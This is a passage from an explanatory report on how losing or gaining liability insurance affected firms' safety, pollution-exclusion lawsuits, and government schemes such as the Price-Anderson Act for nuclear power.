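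GAO's survey found no marked increase in claims-made policies between 1985 and 1986, although Priest in 1987 described their adoption as universal. Businesses that had gone without insurance only because they couldn't find it could buy a policy again once one was available.

The responses that lasted were mostly the ones that were hard to reverse. Owners who had put capital into a new insurer had little reason to close it when prices fell. ACE bought the insurer Chubb in 2016 and took its name, and XL is now part of the French insurer AXA. The 1986 pollution exclusion stayed in the standard policy, and the state laws stayed in force unless a legislature or court removed them. Priest observed in 1987 that cities and schools had not replaced their playground equipment and diving boards, although some insurance had become easier to buy. Cessna kept its piston lines closed throughout the years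 of cheaper insurance and committed to reopening them only after Congress had limited the lawsuits.

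## Did firms become safer or more reckless without cover?

Firms seem to have become safer in some cases and more reckless in others, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The best studies look at other changes rather than following an industry through a wholesale withdrawal of cover: a law that ended pilots' right to sue, a state's closure of its insurance fund, another state's requirement that oil drillers guarantee their clean-up costs, and state laws that made polluters strictly liable. People with a lot to lose seem to take more care after losing cover that didn't depend on how they behaved. Small firms seem to pollute less when they need an insurer's approval to operate, but heavier liability may push dangerous work towards firms that can't pay for the damage.

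### Pilots who lost the right to sue

The 1994 law that brought Cessna back to small aircraft also stopped injured pilots and the families of dead pilots from suing the manufacturer once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. As with the ladders in Priest's argument, the price of an aircraft had included a kind of insurance, and careful pilots paid as much for it as careless ones. The law ended this cover for about 65% of small aircraft on the day it passed, and for most of the rest over the next decade.

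*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the law to test whether the cover had made pilots less careful. A change in liability usually affects both manufacturers and their customers, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Here the manufacturers had designed and built the aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so any improvement in safety almost certainly came from owners and pilots.

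The economists followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after the law, and allowed for each aircraft's model, age and year of manufacture. Aircraft that lost the cover were about 11% less likely to have an accident in a given year. Their usual risk was about 0.74% a year, so the law lowered it by a little under 0.1 percentage points. A separate comparison used only the years after 1994, when aircraft lost the cover one by one as they turned 18, and gave almost the same result. When the economists repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared.

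The version they published in 2012 put the fall at about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The estimate depends partly on how the model treats ageing, and is 19% if the model assumes that risk changes steadily with age. The narrowest test, which compares only aircraft aged 17 and 19, gives a fall of about 15%, but this could be due to chance.

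Pilots seem to have become safer mainly by avoiding risky flights and retiring old aircraft. The share of affected aircraft still in use fell by about 5%, and their night flying hours fell by 67%, although most had flown little at night before. The evidence that pilots flew fewer hours overall is weak, and the survey behind these figures covers only two years after the law.

Pilots may also have flown more carefully after the law. Pilots who crash are not typical of all pilots, so Helland and Tabarrok looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. These should happen to careful and careless pilots more or less equally. Tabarrok reports in his summary that pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans after the law. Accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure, which pilots can do most to prevent, also fell notably.

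The pilots' case is the closest match to the theory's rich owner with a fixed premium, who becomes more careful when the cover ends. Pilots already risked their lives in a crash, yet losing a possible payment still seems to have changed what they did. A company that loses full cover may respond more strongly, because its managers rarely risk their lives, but only if it has enough money to lose.

### Gas stations that left a public fund

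Underground fuel tanks, one of Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples of insurers improving safety, are a test of how much premium design matters. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require tank owners to show they could pay for a leak, with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to pay for clean-ups. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or rusting steel from the 1960s, and a tax on fuel paid most of the cost.

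By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds couldn't pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch.

Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. In 2004 Zurich charged between $185 and $1,850 a year for each tank, depending on its age and whether it had a double wall. In 1997 two insurers quoted $3,800 and $5,610 for a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, and a third refused to cover it. A similar station with new fibreglass tanks would have paid no more than $1,350.

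A Michigan station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would cut this year's private insurance premium by about $3,300 if it replaced them now instead of next year. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing a $100,000 replacement forward by a year costs the owner about $2,700, mainly in interest, so replacing the tanks now is worthwhile. Under the public fund, the owner would save nothing by replacing them early and would do better to wait.

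| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990 to 1994 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996 to 2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this larger drop meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million at an average clean-up cost of $125,000 per leak.

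This assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the switch prevented only about 2,000 leaks. Michigan also started with more old tanks, so it had more room to improve as the federal deadline approached. But its leak rate was lower than Illinois's in most years after the switch, which catching up wouldn't explain.

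Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell by about the same amount in Michigan (56 percentage points) as in Illinois (57). About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which got rid of more tanks, especially old ones. The other half came from stations that closed, which had been leakier than those that closed in Illinois and, after 1995, closed sooner.

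Private insurance might also have encouraged owners to hide leaks, since Zurich raised a station's premium by 10% to 20% after one. Yin and colleagues think hidden leaks are unlikely to explain the results. The fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day. Inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers usually tested a site before paying for it.

Michigan did stop providing cover, but the federal rule made owners replace it, so this study compares two kinds of cover and does not directly test the effect of having none. It supports the theoretical claim that full cover at a fixed price leads to more accidents than full cover priced by risk. If Michigan had let its stations operate without cover, many small ones might have kept their old tanks. One bad leak could easily cost more than a small station's future profits were worth, so its owner would have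 had less to lose than the neighbours.

### Oil drillers who needed a guarantor

Texas oil and gas drillers provide the best evidence on firms that can't pay for the damage they cause. A well that isn't plugged when it stops producing may contaminate groundwater and leak methane, and a driller that went bankrupt could leave the plugging to the state. Most drillers were small. Of the 8,235 that produced oil or gas between 1996 and 2002, about 80% had annual revenue below roughly $1 million, and a fifth had less than $27,000.

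In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every driller to have a bond or similar guarantee. A company that sells a bond promises to pay the state if the driller doesn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a bond's price depended on the driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each driller had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so drillers couldn't delay complying.

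*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the rule to study how bankruptcy protection had affected the industry. The first effect was that many small drillers left. The table, from the paper's online appendix, shows the percentage of drillers that left each year, with each year starting in March. The rule reached all drillers during 2002.

| Size of driller | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
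|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Among drillers of all sizes, the rule raised the exit rate by five to seven percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10%. Most of the wells kept producing. The smaller 80% of drillers cut their output by about 5%, and many sold their leases. Of the best leases held by the smallest 60% of drillers, 12.8% changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in the years before and after. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Boomhower thinks some of the lost output may have cost society more than it was worth.

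The drillers that left were also less likely to abandon their wells. Before the rule, departing drillers abandoned about 0.08 wells for every lease they operated, and afterwards about 0.025. The total number of abandoned wells fell from about 16 a month to about three.

Drillers broke the state's water protection rules about a quarter less often after the law passed. The improvement came from small drillers, while large ones behaved much as before. The American Economic Association's summary attributes part of the drop to better practices and the rest to small drillers producing less and the worst offenders leaving.

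Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, but this is the least certain of the results. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual drillers, so the figure covers the whole state, and it seems large for a rule that hardly affected the biggest firms. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to over 90%.

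The timing also complicates the findings on both blowouts and rule violations. Boomhower measures the change from June 2001, when the law passed, but no driller needed the new guarantee until March 2002. Some drillers may have improved their records early to get a cheaper bond. Texas changed several other oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, but these changes were mostly procedural and probably don't explain the improvement.

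In Texas, the reverse of a withdrawal happened. Small drillers who had no guarantor got one that cared about their record, which seems to have reduced the harm they did. Much of the improvement came from choosing who was allowed to drill, so not every small driller necessarily became more careful.

### Passing dangerous work to smaller firms

A large company facing new liability can also let a smaller company do the dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Allied sold the firm its raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 by then and never paid.

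Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that moving dangerous work elsewhere is especially attractive when it causes diseases that take a long time to appear, because the damages can be enormous and a company has decades to move the work before the claims arrive. They found that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s went along with a substantial change in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries, and they suggest that large firms were shedding dangerous work. Another possible explanation is that liability raised established firms' costs and therefore prices, which can attract new firms even if nobody is trying to escape a lawsuit.

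In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, the source of the Kepone story, Alberini and Austin (1999) looked for the same pattern in chemical spills. By 1995, 40 states had their own versions of Superfund that made polluters strictly liable, up from 27 in 1987. The other states held polluters liable only for negligence. Alberini and Austin counted the people injured in spills at industrial sites in each state from 1987 to 1995.

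Estimates of how strict liability affected injuries vary so much with the method that they are weak evidence either way. States with strict liability recorded more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it, or about 40% more after allowing for permanent differences between states. But states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin modelled each state's decision to adopt it, strict liability was associated with fewer than half as many injuries. Among states that had already adopted it, injuries fell by only about 10% every five years.

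Alberini and Austin take their comparison of small and large plants as a sign that strict liability led large firms to hand risky work to small ones. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 workers was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In states with negligence rules, a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with a 1.73% increase in injuries.

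*Accidents Waiting to Happen* uses data on plants, not companies, so some of the small plants may have belonged to large firms with plenty of assets. It also has no data on insurance. According to the abstract of another version, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow because of the laws. Large firms may therefore have given more dangerous work to existing small firms.

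Although neither study looks at insurers leaving a market, both are relevant because an exclusion, like a stricter liability law, makes a firm pay for more of the harm it causes. Alberini and Austin's data begin in 1987, a year after the standard policy began excluding almost all pollution, so the firms in their study were probably uninsured for new spills unless they had specialist cover. If those firms responded to liability by passing work to small firms, a company that loses its cover has a similar reason to do so.

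A 2026 study shows that the problem persists in the oil industry. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% typically changed operators each year, and the least valuable wells changed hands most often, usually passing to a smaller company. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to be plugged five years after a sale than wells that had stayed with the same operator. Those that large firms sold to small ones were about nine points less likely to be plugged than those that large firms kept.

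Plugging a well costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a large company can save a lot by selling an old well to a firm that may never plug it. A sale can also be innocent, because small firms often have lower running costs and can keep a poor well going for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. The lower plugging rate after sales suggests that some sellers were avoiding the cost, but it doesn't show how many intended to.

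### How far do the results apply in reverse?

The theory considered rich and poor owners, each with either a fixed premium or one that fell as they took more care. The studies provide some evidence on three of these four cases.

| Owner | What theory predicts after losing cover | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, fixed premium | Safer | Pilots had fewer accidents after losing the right to sue |
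| Rich, premium fell with care | No change | Large Texas drillers behaved much the same before and after needing a guarantor |
| Poor, fixed premium | No change | No direct test, because Michigan's small stations had to buy new cover |
| Poor, premium fell with care | More dangerous | Small Texas drillers became safer when they needed a guarantor |

The Texas results are the main reason to worry about insurers withdrawing from poor firms, but a withdrawal would not simply reverse those results. If bond sellers left Texas and the rule stayed in force, small drillers without enough assets would have to stop work, much as some uninsured waste sites did in 1985. They could operate without a guarantee again only if Texas also dropped the rule, which would put them closer to the position of most businesses that lost pollution cover in 1986.

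Some safety improvements would also outlast the insurance that produced them. A Michigan owner who put in fibreglass tanks in 1996 to get a lower premium wouldn't dig them up if the insurer left ten years later. The damage would come slowly, as owners put off the next replacement or neglected their leak detectors, so a study of only the first few years after a withdrawal could miss much of the harm. Insurance requirements can also drive out bad operators, but that gain is easier to lose, because new ones can start up as soon as nobody asks for proof of cover.

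The risks in these studies were also unusually easy for insurers to judge. A tank's age and material are good predictors of leaks, and a driller's record of violations is public. The harm usually appears within a few years and can be traced to a particular site. The Michigan and Texas results are therefore probably an upper limit on how much safety a poor firm's neighbours lose when an insurer leaves. The loss should be smaller for risks like asbestos disease, where insurers had much less information.

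## What did exclusions do to the lawsuits?

People hurt by pollution still sued polluters, but exclusions added a second set of lawsuits, in which polluters and their insurers fought over whether the policy paid. These disputes continued for decades after insurers thought they had settled the question by rewriting the policy. In the late 1980s, they helped make legal and other dispute costs most of what insurers spent on old waste dumps. The effect on injured people is harder to document. Court records show that the wording of a claimant's complaint can decide whether an insurer has to defend the case, but not how many people never sued because the defendant had no cover.

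### Did "sudden" mean quick?

Courts split over whether the 1970 exclusion, with its exception for "sudden and accidental" pollution, left slow leaks covered. *Morton Intern. v. General Acc. Ins* (1993), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, concerned a plant that had discharged mercury into a creek for over forty years. An estimated 268 tons of toxic waste, mostly mercury, lay under the site. The state sued the plant's owners, and their insurers refused to defend them. In 1983 the court held the owners liable for the clean-up. Morton, which had taken over one of the owners, was still disputing with the insurers in 1993 over who would pay the cost.

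The court agreed with the insurers that "sudden" had something to do with time, and took it to describe a release that begins abruptly, however long it then lasts. But it refused to enforce the clause as written because insurers' rating bodies had told state regulators in a 1970 memorandum that existing policies already excluded most pollution and that the new clause merely "clarifies this situation". The court called the claim about existing policies untrue. In 1966 the industry had told the same New Jersey department that the wording it was then introducing removed any suggestion that an accident had to be sudden.

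A business had to take the standard policy or go without, so only state regulators, when they reviewed the policy, could object or ask for lower premiums in return for less cover. The court therefore held insurers to the regulators' reasonable understanding that the clause excluded only the intentional release of a known pollutant. This reading did not help deliberate polluters, and two lower courts had already found that the plant's operators intended the damage.

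Insurers had described the clause in similar terms to the public. In April 1970 the president of the Insurance Company of North America said his company would no longer insure businesses that knowingly dumped waste, and that he hoped the exclusion would encourage them to clean up their manufacturing. A clause limited to knowing polluters would have served that purpose. The broader version that insurers later defended in court also removed cover for companies that didn't know their tanks were leaking.

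### Is a faulty furnace pollution?

The 1986 exclusion dropped the words "sudden and accidental", which ended that argument for new policies but started one about what counts as a "pollutant". In September 1990 a furnace in a commercial building in Lincolnshire, Illinois, gave off carbon monoxide, and several people who worked there fell ill. Six of them sued the owners, Harvey and Nina Koloms, for failing to maintain the furnace. The insurer agreed to defend the couple but reserved the right to dispute cover, and asked a court to rule that it owed them nothing.

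The insurer had a strong case on the wording. The policy defined a pollutant as any gaseous "irritant or contaminant", including fumes, and federal law lists carbon monoxide as an air pollutant. The owners replied that almost any substance irritates or harms somebody. A literal reading would exclude an injury to someone who slips on spilled drain cleaner.

In *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court sided with the owners. It accepted that each word of the pollution exclusion was specific, but found that the clause as a whole was so broad that its meaning was uncertain when applied to a furnace. Courts read uncertain policy wording against the insurer that wrote it. The court also found that insurers had written the exclusion to avoid the cost of environmental clean-ups and lawsuits, so it limited the exclusion to "traditional environmental pollution".

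The insurer pointed out that the 1986 version no longer required the pollutant to reach land, air or water, which suggested a wider exclusion. The court thought that requirement had been redundant, because "discharge" and "release" were already environmental terms. This is the weakest part of the court's reasoning, since drafters who delete limiting words usually mean to remove the limit. Justice Heiple, dissenting, accused the majority of rewriting the contract and said the ruling's only principle was that "words have no meaning".

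A Maryland appeals court had reached the opposite result in 1994 over carbon monoxide from a blocked chimney flue. It noted that the clause never mentions industry, and that insurers put it into policies for ordinary businesses and even homeowners. Each state's courts have the last word on that state's contract law. Some stop at the text if it is clear, some ask what the clause was for, and some ask what cover an ordinary customer would have expected. According to *Reason and pollution*, a law journal article, courts applied the exclusion to classic pollution but divided roughly equally over other injuries from chemicals. New Jersey's Supreme Court chose the narrow reading in 2005, in a case about fumes from a floor sealant, again relying on what regulators had expected (Law Journal Newsletters, *Case Briefs*, 2005).

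### Forever chemicals and sterilising gas

The newest disputes concern PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in firefighting foam, non-stick pans and stain-resistant cloth. One group of federal cases over the foam contained more than 12,000 lawsuits by November 2025, according to *PFAS Litigation and Insurance Coverage Update* (2025), a review by Simpson Thacher, a law firm that represents insurers.

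Several courts have treated claims by people who handled the foam differently from claims by people exposed to its chemicals in the environment. In February 2025 a federal court in California ruled that insurers had to defend National Foam, a manufacturer, against a suit over injuries from ordinary use of the foam, but not against suits over contaminated drinking water. The judge reasoned that whether something counts as pollution depends on how it causes harm as well as on what the substance is. The judge refused National Foam's request for a ruling on 182 other claims from people who had used the foam, because the company hadn't shown that each claim involved foam it sold after it began operating in June 2013.

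Even a demand to clean up the environment can fall outside the exclusion if the policy contains an exception. New York State told the town of Harrietstown to deal with contamination at its airport, where crews had used the foam both on crashes and for routine purposes. The town's policies excluded pollution unless a crash, fire, explosion or collision caused it. In May 2026 a federal appeals court held that the insurers had to defend the town until they could show with certainty that the whole claim was excluded (Simpson Thacher, *Second Circuit Holds Insurer Owes a Duty to Defend PFAS Environmental Claim*, 2026).

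Insurers have done better with ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Residents of Willowbrook, Illinois, alleged that a sterilisation plant had released it for more than 35 years and given some of them cancer. The plant's owners held a state permit for the emissions and argued that permitted emissions were not "traditional environmental pollution". Earlier Illinois appeal rulings supported them.

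The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the argument in January 2026, in *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh*. The clause did not mention permits, and Griffith would not have needed one if the gas weren't pollution. In March the federal appeals court that had asked for the state court's view ruled for the insurer. B. Braun, a medical products company facing similar claims, had a more generous policy that still covered releases regulators had cleared. This didn't help, because in December 2025 another appeals court found that the company's permits didn't deal with ethylene oxide, as Simpson Thacher's *Third Circuit and Illinois Supreme Court Each Hold That a Pollution Exclusion* (2026) explains.

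| Who made the claim | Court and date | Did the pollution exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| People who used National Foam's foam | Federal court, California, February 2025 | No |
| A city and residents whose water contained PFAS from it | Same ruling | Yes |
| People who used Tyco's foam | Wisconsin trial court, July 2025 | No |
| Claimants over water contaminated by Tyco's foam | Wisconsin trial court, December 2024 | Yes |
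| New York State, over Harrietstown's airport | Second Circuit, May 2026 | Possibly not, so the insurers must defend |
| Claimants over B. Braun's ethylene oxide | Third Circuit, December 2025 | Yes |
| Residents near the Willowbrook plant | Seventh Circuit, March 2026 | Yes |

Insurers can also win by citing a different clause. An Ohio federal judge ruled that an insurer didn't have to defend its customer against a suit by firefighters because the policy excluded "any" bodily injury arising from the customer's operations, according to Law360's *Firefighter Suit Sparks New Insurer Defense For PFAS Claims*.

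Forty years after the 1986 exclusion, a company still can't always tell from its policy whether it is insured. In Illinois, appeal rulings favored permit holders until the state's top court overruled those decisions. In Bloomberg Government's *Insurers Score Decisive Win in Illinois on Pollution Exclusion* (2026), the insurance law professor Jeffrey Stempel suggests that the ruling will affect few companies, because most of those likely to face environmental claims presumably have separate pollution cover or other protection by now. That is probably right for large manufacturers, but plating shops and other small firms that never bought a separate policy lack that protection.

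### What the fights cost

In *Superfund and Transaction Costs*, a RAND study, Acton, Dixon and colleagues (1992) separated what insurers and very large industrial firms spent on cleaning up Superfund sites from their transaction costs, meaning the cost of resolving who was responsible. RAND estimated that transaction costs made up 88% of insurers' spending from 1986 to 1989 and 32% of liable companies' spending through 1991, according to *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994).

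The 88% includes the cost of defending policyholders against the government and other polluters, a service the policyholders had paid for. Dixon's summary doesn't separate this from the cost of fighting the policyholders themselves. The figure also covers an early period, and lawyers start work years before anyone digs up the waste. RAND therefore expected transaction costs' share of all private spending to fall from 36% through 1991 to between 23% and 31% by the time the clean-ups were finished.

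RAND's figures also imply that insurers supplied only about 7% of the $11.3 billion that private parties had spent by 1991, assuming 88% of insurers' spending still went to transaction costs. The liable companies therefore paid most of the roughly $4 billion in transaction costs, because they were fighting the government and each other as well as their insurers.

GAO's survey of large insurers shows a similar pattern. Nine of them paid roughly $105 million on pollution claims closed in 1989, an average of nearly $12 million each. Insurers in the survey spent an average of $15.8 million each that year on pollution lawsuits, including both coverage disputes and suits brought against their customers.

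While companies and their insurers fought over coverage, both could avoid setting money aside. Bhagavatula, Brown and Murphy noted in *Estimation of Liabilities Due to Inactive Hazardous Waste Sites* (1994) that industrial companies generally told shareholders that insurance would cover their pollution liabilities, while insurers often told theirs that the policies didn't apply. They estimated that insurers had paid $5.4 billion through 1993, out of an eventual bill of about $70 billion. In July 1993 the federal securities regulator told companies to report these liabilities separately from the insurance money they hoped to collect.

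An uncertain exclusion can also leave a company with less reason to be careful than a watertight one would, and with no supervision from its insurer. The plating shop facing a possible $2 million clean-up bore an average of $10,000 a year with cover and $20,000 without it. If a court is equally likely to uphold or reject the exclusion, the shop bears $15,000, plus legal costs. Its insurer believes it has excluded the risk, so it charges nothing for it and sends nobody to inspect the tanks.

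### What changed for the people who were hurt

Claimants' lawyers want defendants to have insurers, and they have gone to court to help the companies they sue. In the Willowbrook case, the Illinois Trial Lawyers Association and the Vantage Ethylene Oxide Settlement Participants filed briefs on the same side as the American Chemistry Council.

Claimants can also make coverage more likely by how they describe their injuries. An insurer's duty to defend depends on what the complaint alleges, so a complaint that a firefighter handled foam may bring in an insurer where a complaint that he drank polluted water would not. In an earlier case about groundwater in the Illinois village of Crestwood, a federal appeals court remarked that the claimants had "inadvertently but unmistakably" shown that the exclusion applied by describing the contamination in such detail.

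Vague complaints can also help policyholders get their insurers to defend them. In 2021 a federal court in Texas ordered an insurer to defend suits that gave no dates for the injuries, because the harm might have occurred during the policy period. A Michigan court did the same where the complaints left it unclear whether the releases had been sudden. The law firm Simpson Thacher calls this a recurring difficulty for insurers.

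These rulings document that wording matters. They don't show that lawyers write complaints with the insurer in mind, although it would be surprising if experienced ones never did. A lawyer may simply not know the dates yet. The tactic also has limits:

- Too little detail can lose the case. A federal court in New York dismissed a suit over PFAS in orange juice because the buyer hadn't plausibly alleged that the juice he bought contained any.
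- Some facts leave no choice. People who breathed gas from the Willowbrook plant could hardly claim to have handled its product.
- Careful wording wins a defence more easily than a payment, which still depends on proof.

Injured people can still collect without an insurer if the defendant has plenty of money. The Willowbrook plant's owners settled with claimants and paid damages while their insurer was refusing to defend them. According to WCBU (2026), a public radio station, the current parent company settled 97 ethylene oxide claims for $30.9 million in April 2025 and another 129 for $34 million that July, or roughly $320,000 and $260,000 each. The exclusion also left the companies with a legal bill of $150 million, according to Law360's *Griffith Foods International Inc., et al v. National Union Fire Insurance Company*. Gibson Dunn (2026), the insurer's law firm, counts nearly 1,000 suits,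 so the defence cost about $150,000 a suit.

Smaller defendants can end up fighting plaintiffs and their own insurers at once. In July 2026 four insurers asked an Ohio court to rule that they need not defend Standard Textile Carolina in a South Carolina PFAS suit or cover its liability, Romero (2026) reported in *CNA insurers ask court to end PFAS coverage for textile company*. The insurers had already agreed to defend the company. It has since accused them of breaching their policies by agreeing to defend it and then suing over coverage, according to Law360's *CNA Seeks To Nix Textile Co.'s PFAS Bad Faith Counterclaims*.

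A claimant negotiating with a company in this position doesn't know how much money is available for a settlement. The people poisoned by the Lincolnshire furnace in 1990 still had suits pending in 1996, when an appeals court ruled on the owners' insurance coverage, though the rulings don't show that the coverage dispute caused the delay. In some states, a defendant whose insurer has refused to defend it can settle by giving the claimant its rights against the insurer, and the claimant then takes over the coverage dispute.

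The effect on claims against poor defendants is mostly inferred. Suppose fumes from a small plating shop injure a man who works next door. He has an even chance of winning $600,000, and his lawyer would spend $70,000 on the case in return for a third of whatever the man collects. If the shop has $1 million of cover, the lawyer can expect an average fee of $100,000 and takes the case. If the policy excludes fumes and the shop owns only $200,000, the lawyer turns the man away, because the average fee is at most $33,000, and less once the shop has paid its own lawyers out of the same $200,000.

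Nobody knows how many suits were never filed, because they leave no court record. The asbestos litigation gives some indirect evidence that lawyers look for defendants who can pay, since they moved on to companies with weaker links to asbestos as the main manufacturers went bankrupt. A defendant's ability to pay matters less to government agencies, which don't need to earn a fee from the case, but the Environmental Protection Agency still collected nothing from the bankrupt maker of Kepone.

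If poor, uninsured firms do face fewer suits, the theory of judgment-proof firms understates the problem, because it assumes that victims always sue. The chemical plant owner with $30 million and no insurance stood to save $0.3 million a year by installing the containment system. If the neighbours sued after only half of all leaks, because their lawyers doubted they could collect, the saving would fall to $0.15 million. The exclusion would then also have weakened the owner's reason to be careful, by making the company less worth suing.

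## What happened where governments replaced the missing cover?

The US federal government filled a gap that insurers had left in four cases: nuclear power in 1957, swine flu vaccine in 1976, childhood vaccines in 1986 and terrorism in 2002. All four schemes kept the product or the cover on sale. They differed in how much of the loss fell on the companies that could prevent it, and reactor owners bore the most.

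### Nuclear power

By the mid-1950s insurers had never sold any American industry more than $15 million of liability cover. A reactor accident could cost far more, and insurers had no past accidents on which to base a price. Electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without cover. Insurers formed a pool that could offer $60 million, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of federal money. The act also capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, the sum of the two, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

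Ordinary American property and liability policies still exclude nuclear accidents, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, so a family whose house is contaminated claims under the power plant's policy instead of its own. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), designed that policy to match the standard exclusion closely. The policy also covers anyone else who contributed to the accident, such as the supplier of a faulty valve. After a severe accident, victims have to prove only that the release harmed them, because the insurers and the owner give up most of their legal defences. Companies that lost pollution cover in 1986 had no matching policy.

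The money now comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | ANI | $500 million per site |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% more |
| Above that | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | Not fixed |

The first two layers come to about $16.3 billion, which is now the cap. The federal share shrank as more reactors joined, and for large reactors it effectively disappeared in 1982. Owners pay the second layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full amount would take almost seven years to arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that this limit could slow payments to the public.

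The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the only serious test so far. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

ANI also kept selling cover through the liability crisis of the mid-1980s, and it raised its limit by 50% after the attacks of September 2001. Its market is unusually secure because the law requires reactor owners to buy as much private cover as they can get on reasonable terms. But the $60 million of cover available in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, so the pool now covers no more in real terms than it did at the start.

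### What reactor owners still had to lose

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspects the plants it insures. Its *Engineering for Safety* describes engineers who collect information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely. Trout reports that the engineers' ratings of plants agree fairly well with those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own inspectors.

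The ratings affect the premium only modestly. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025. The reactor's size and location affect the premium most, and the owner can't change either once the plant is built. ANI holds about three-quarters of each premium for ten years and then returns part of it. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so careful owners don't get a larger share back than careless ones.

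Reactor owners have much more at stake in their own plants. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost fourteen times what insurers paid for harm to the public. The NRC now requires $1.06 billion of insurance for on-site clean-up, and only the industry's own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells it. In 2019 NEIL also carried 27% of the risk under ANI's liability policies. Reactor owners therefore pay for each other's accidents through NEIL as well as through the second layer.

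The second layer charges every owner the same amount per reactor, even the owner of a badly run plant that melts down. Dubin and Rothwell calculated in *Preparing for the Improbable* that these payments encourage owners to install safety systems sooner, but that payments scaled to each reactor's risk would encourage them more.

Sharing losses can also give owners a reason to police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' reactors. The blogger Devanney argues that they did this because they realised they were each other's insurers. That seems to be at most a small part of the reason, because the second layer then amounted to only about $5 million per reactor, and claims from the accident never reached it. Owners had more to fear from losing a plant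 of their own, or from a public backlash that closed them all.

### Did the insurers judge the risk better than the government?

Trout argues that insurers can price rare disasters well when they cover them knowingly. His main evidence is that insurers estimated the rate of serious reactor accidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while the estimate in a 1975 government report was 1 in 20,000.

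In a 1981 study for the NRC, Chernick and colleagues inferred the first figure from insurance premiums; no insurer had stated it. The average liability premium was $380,000 per reactor a year, which left $266,000 for claims after expenses of roughly 30%. If a major accident cost the insurers $92.5 million, they would break even with about one accident every 350 reactor-years. After adjusting for interest and refunds, and comparing property insurance premiums, Chernick and colleagues settled on 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

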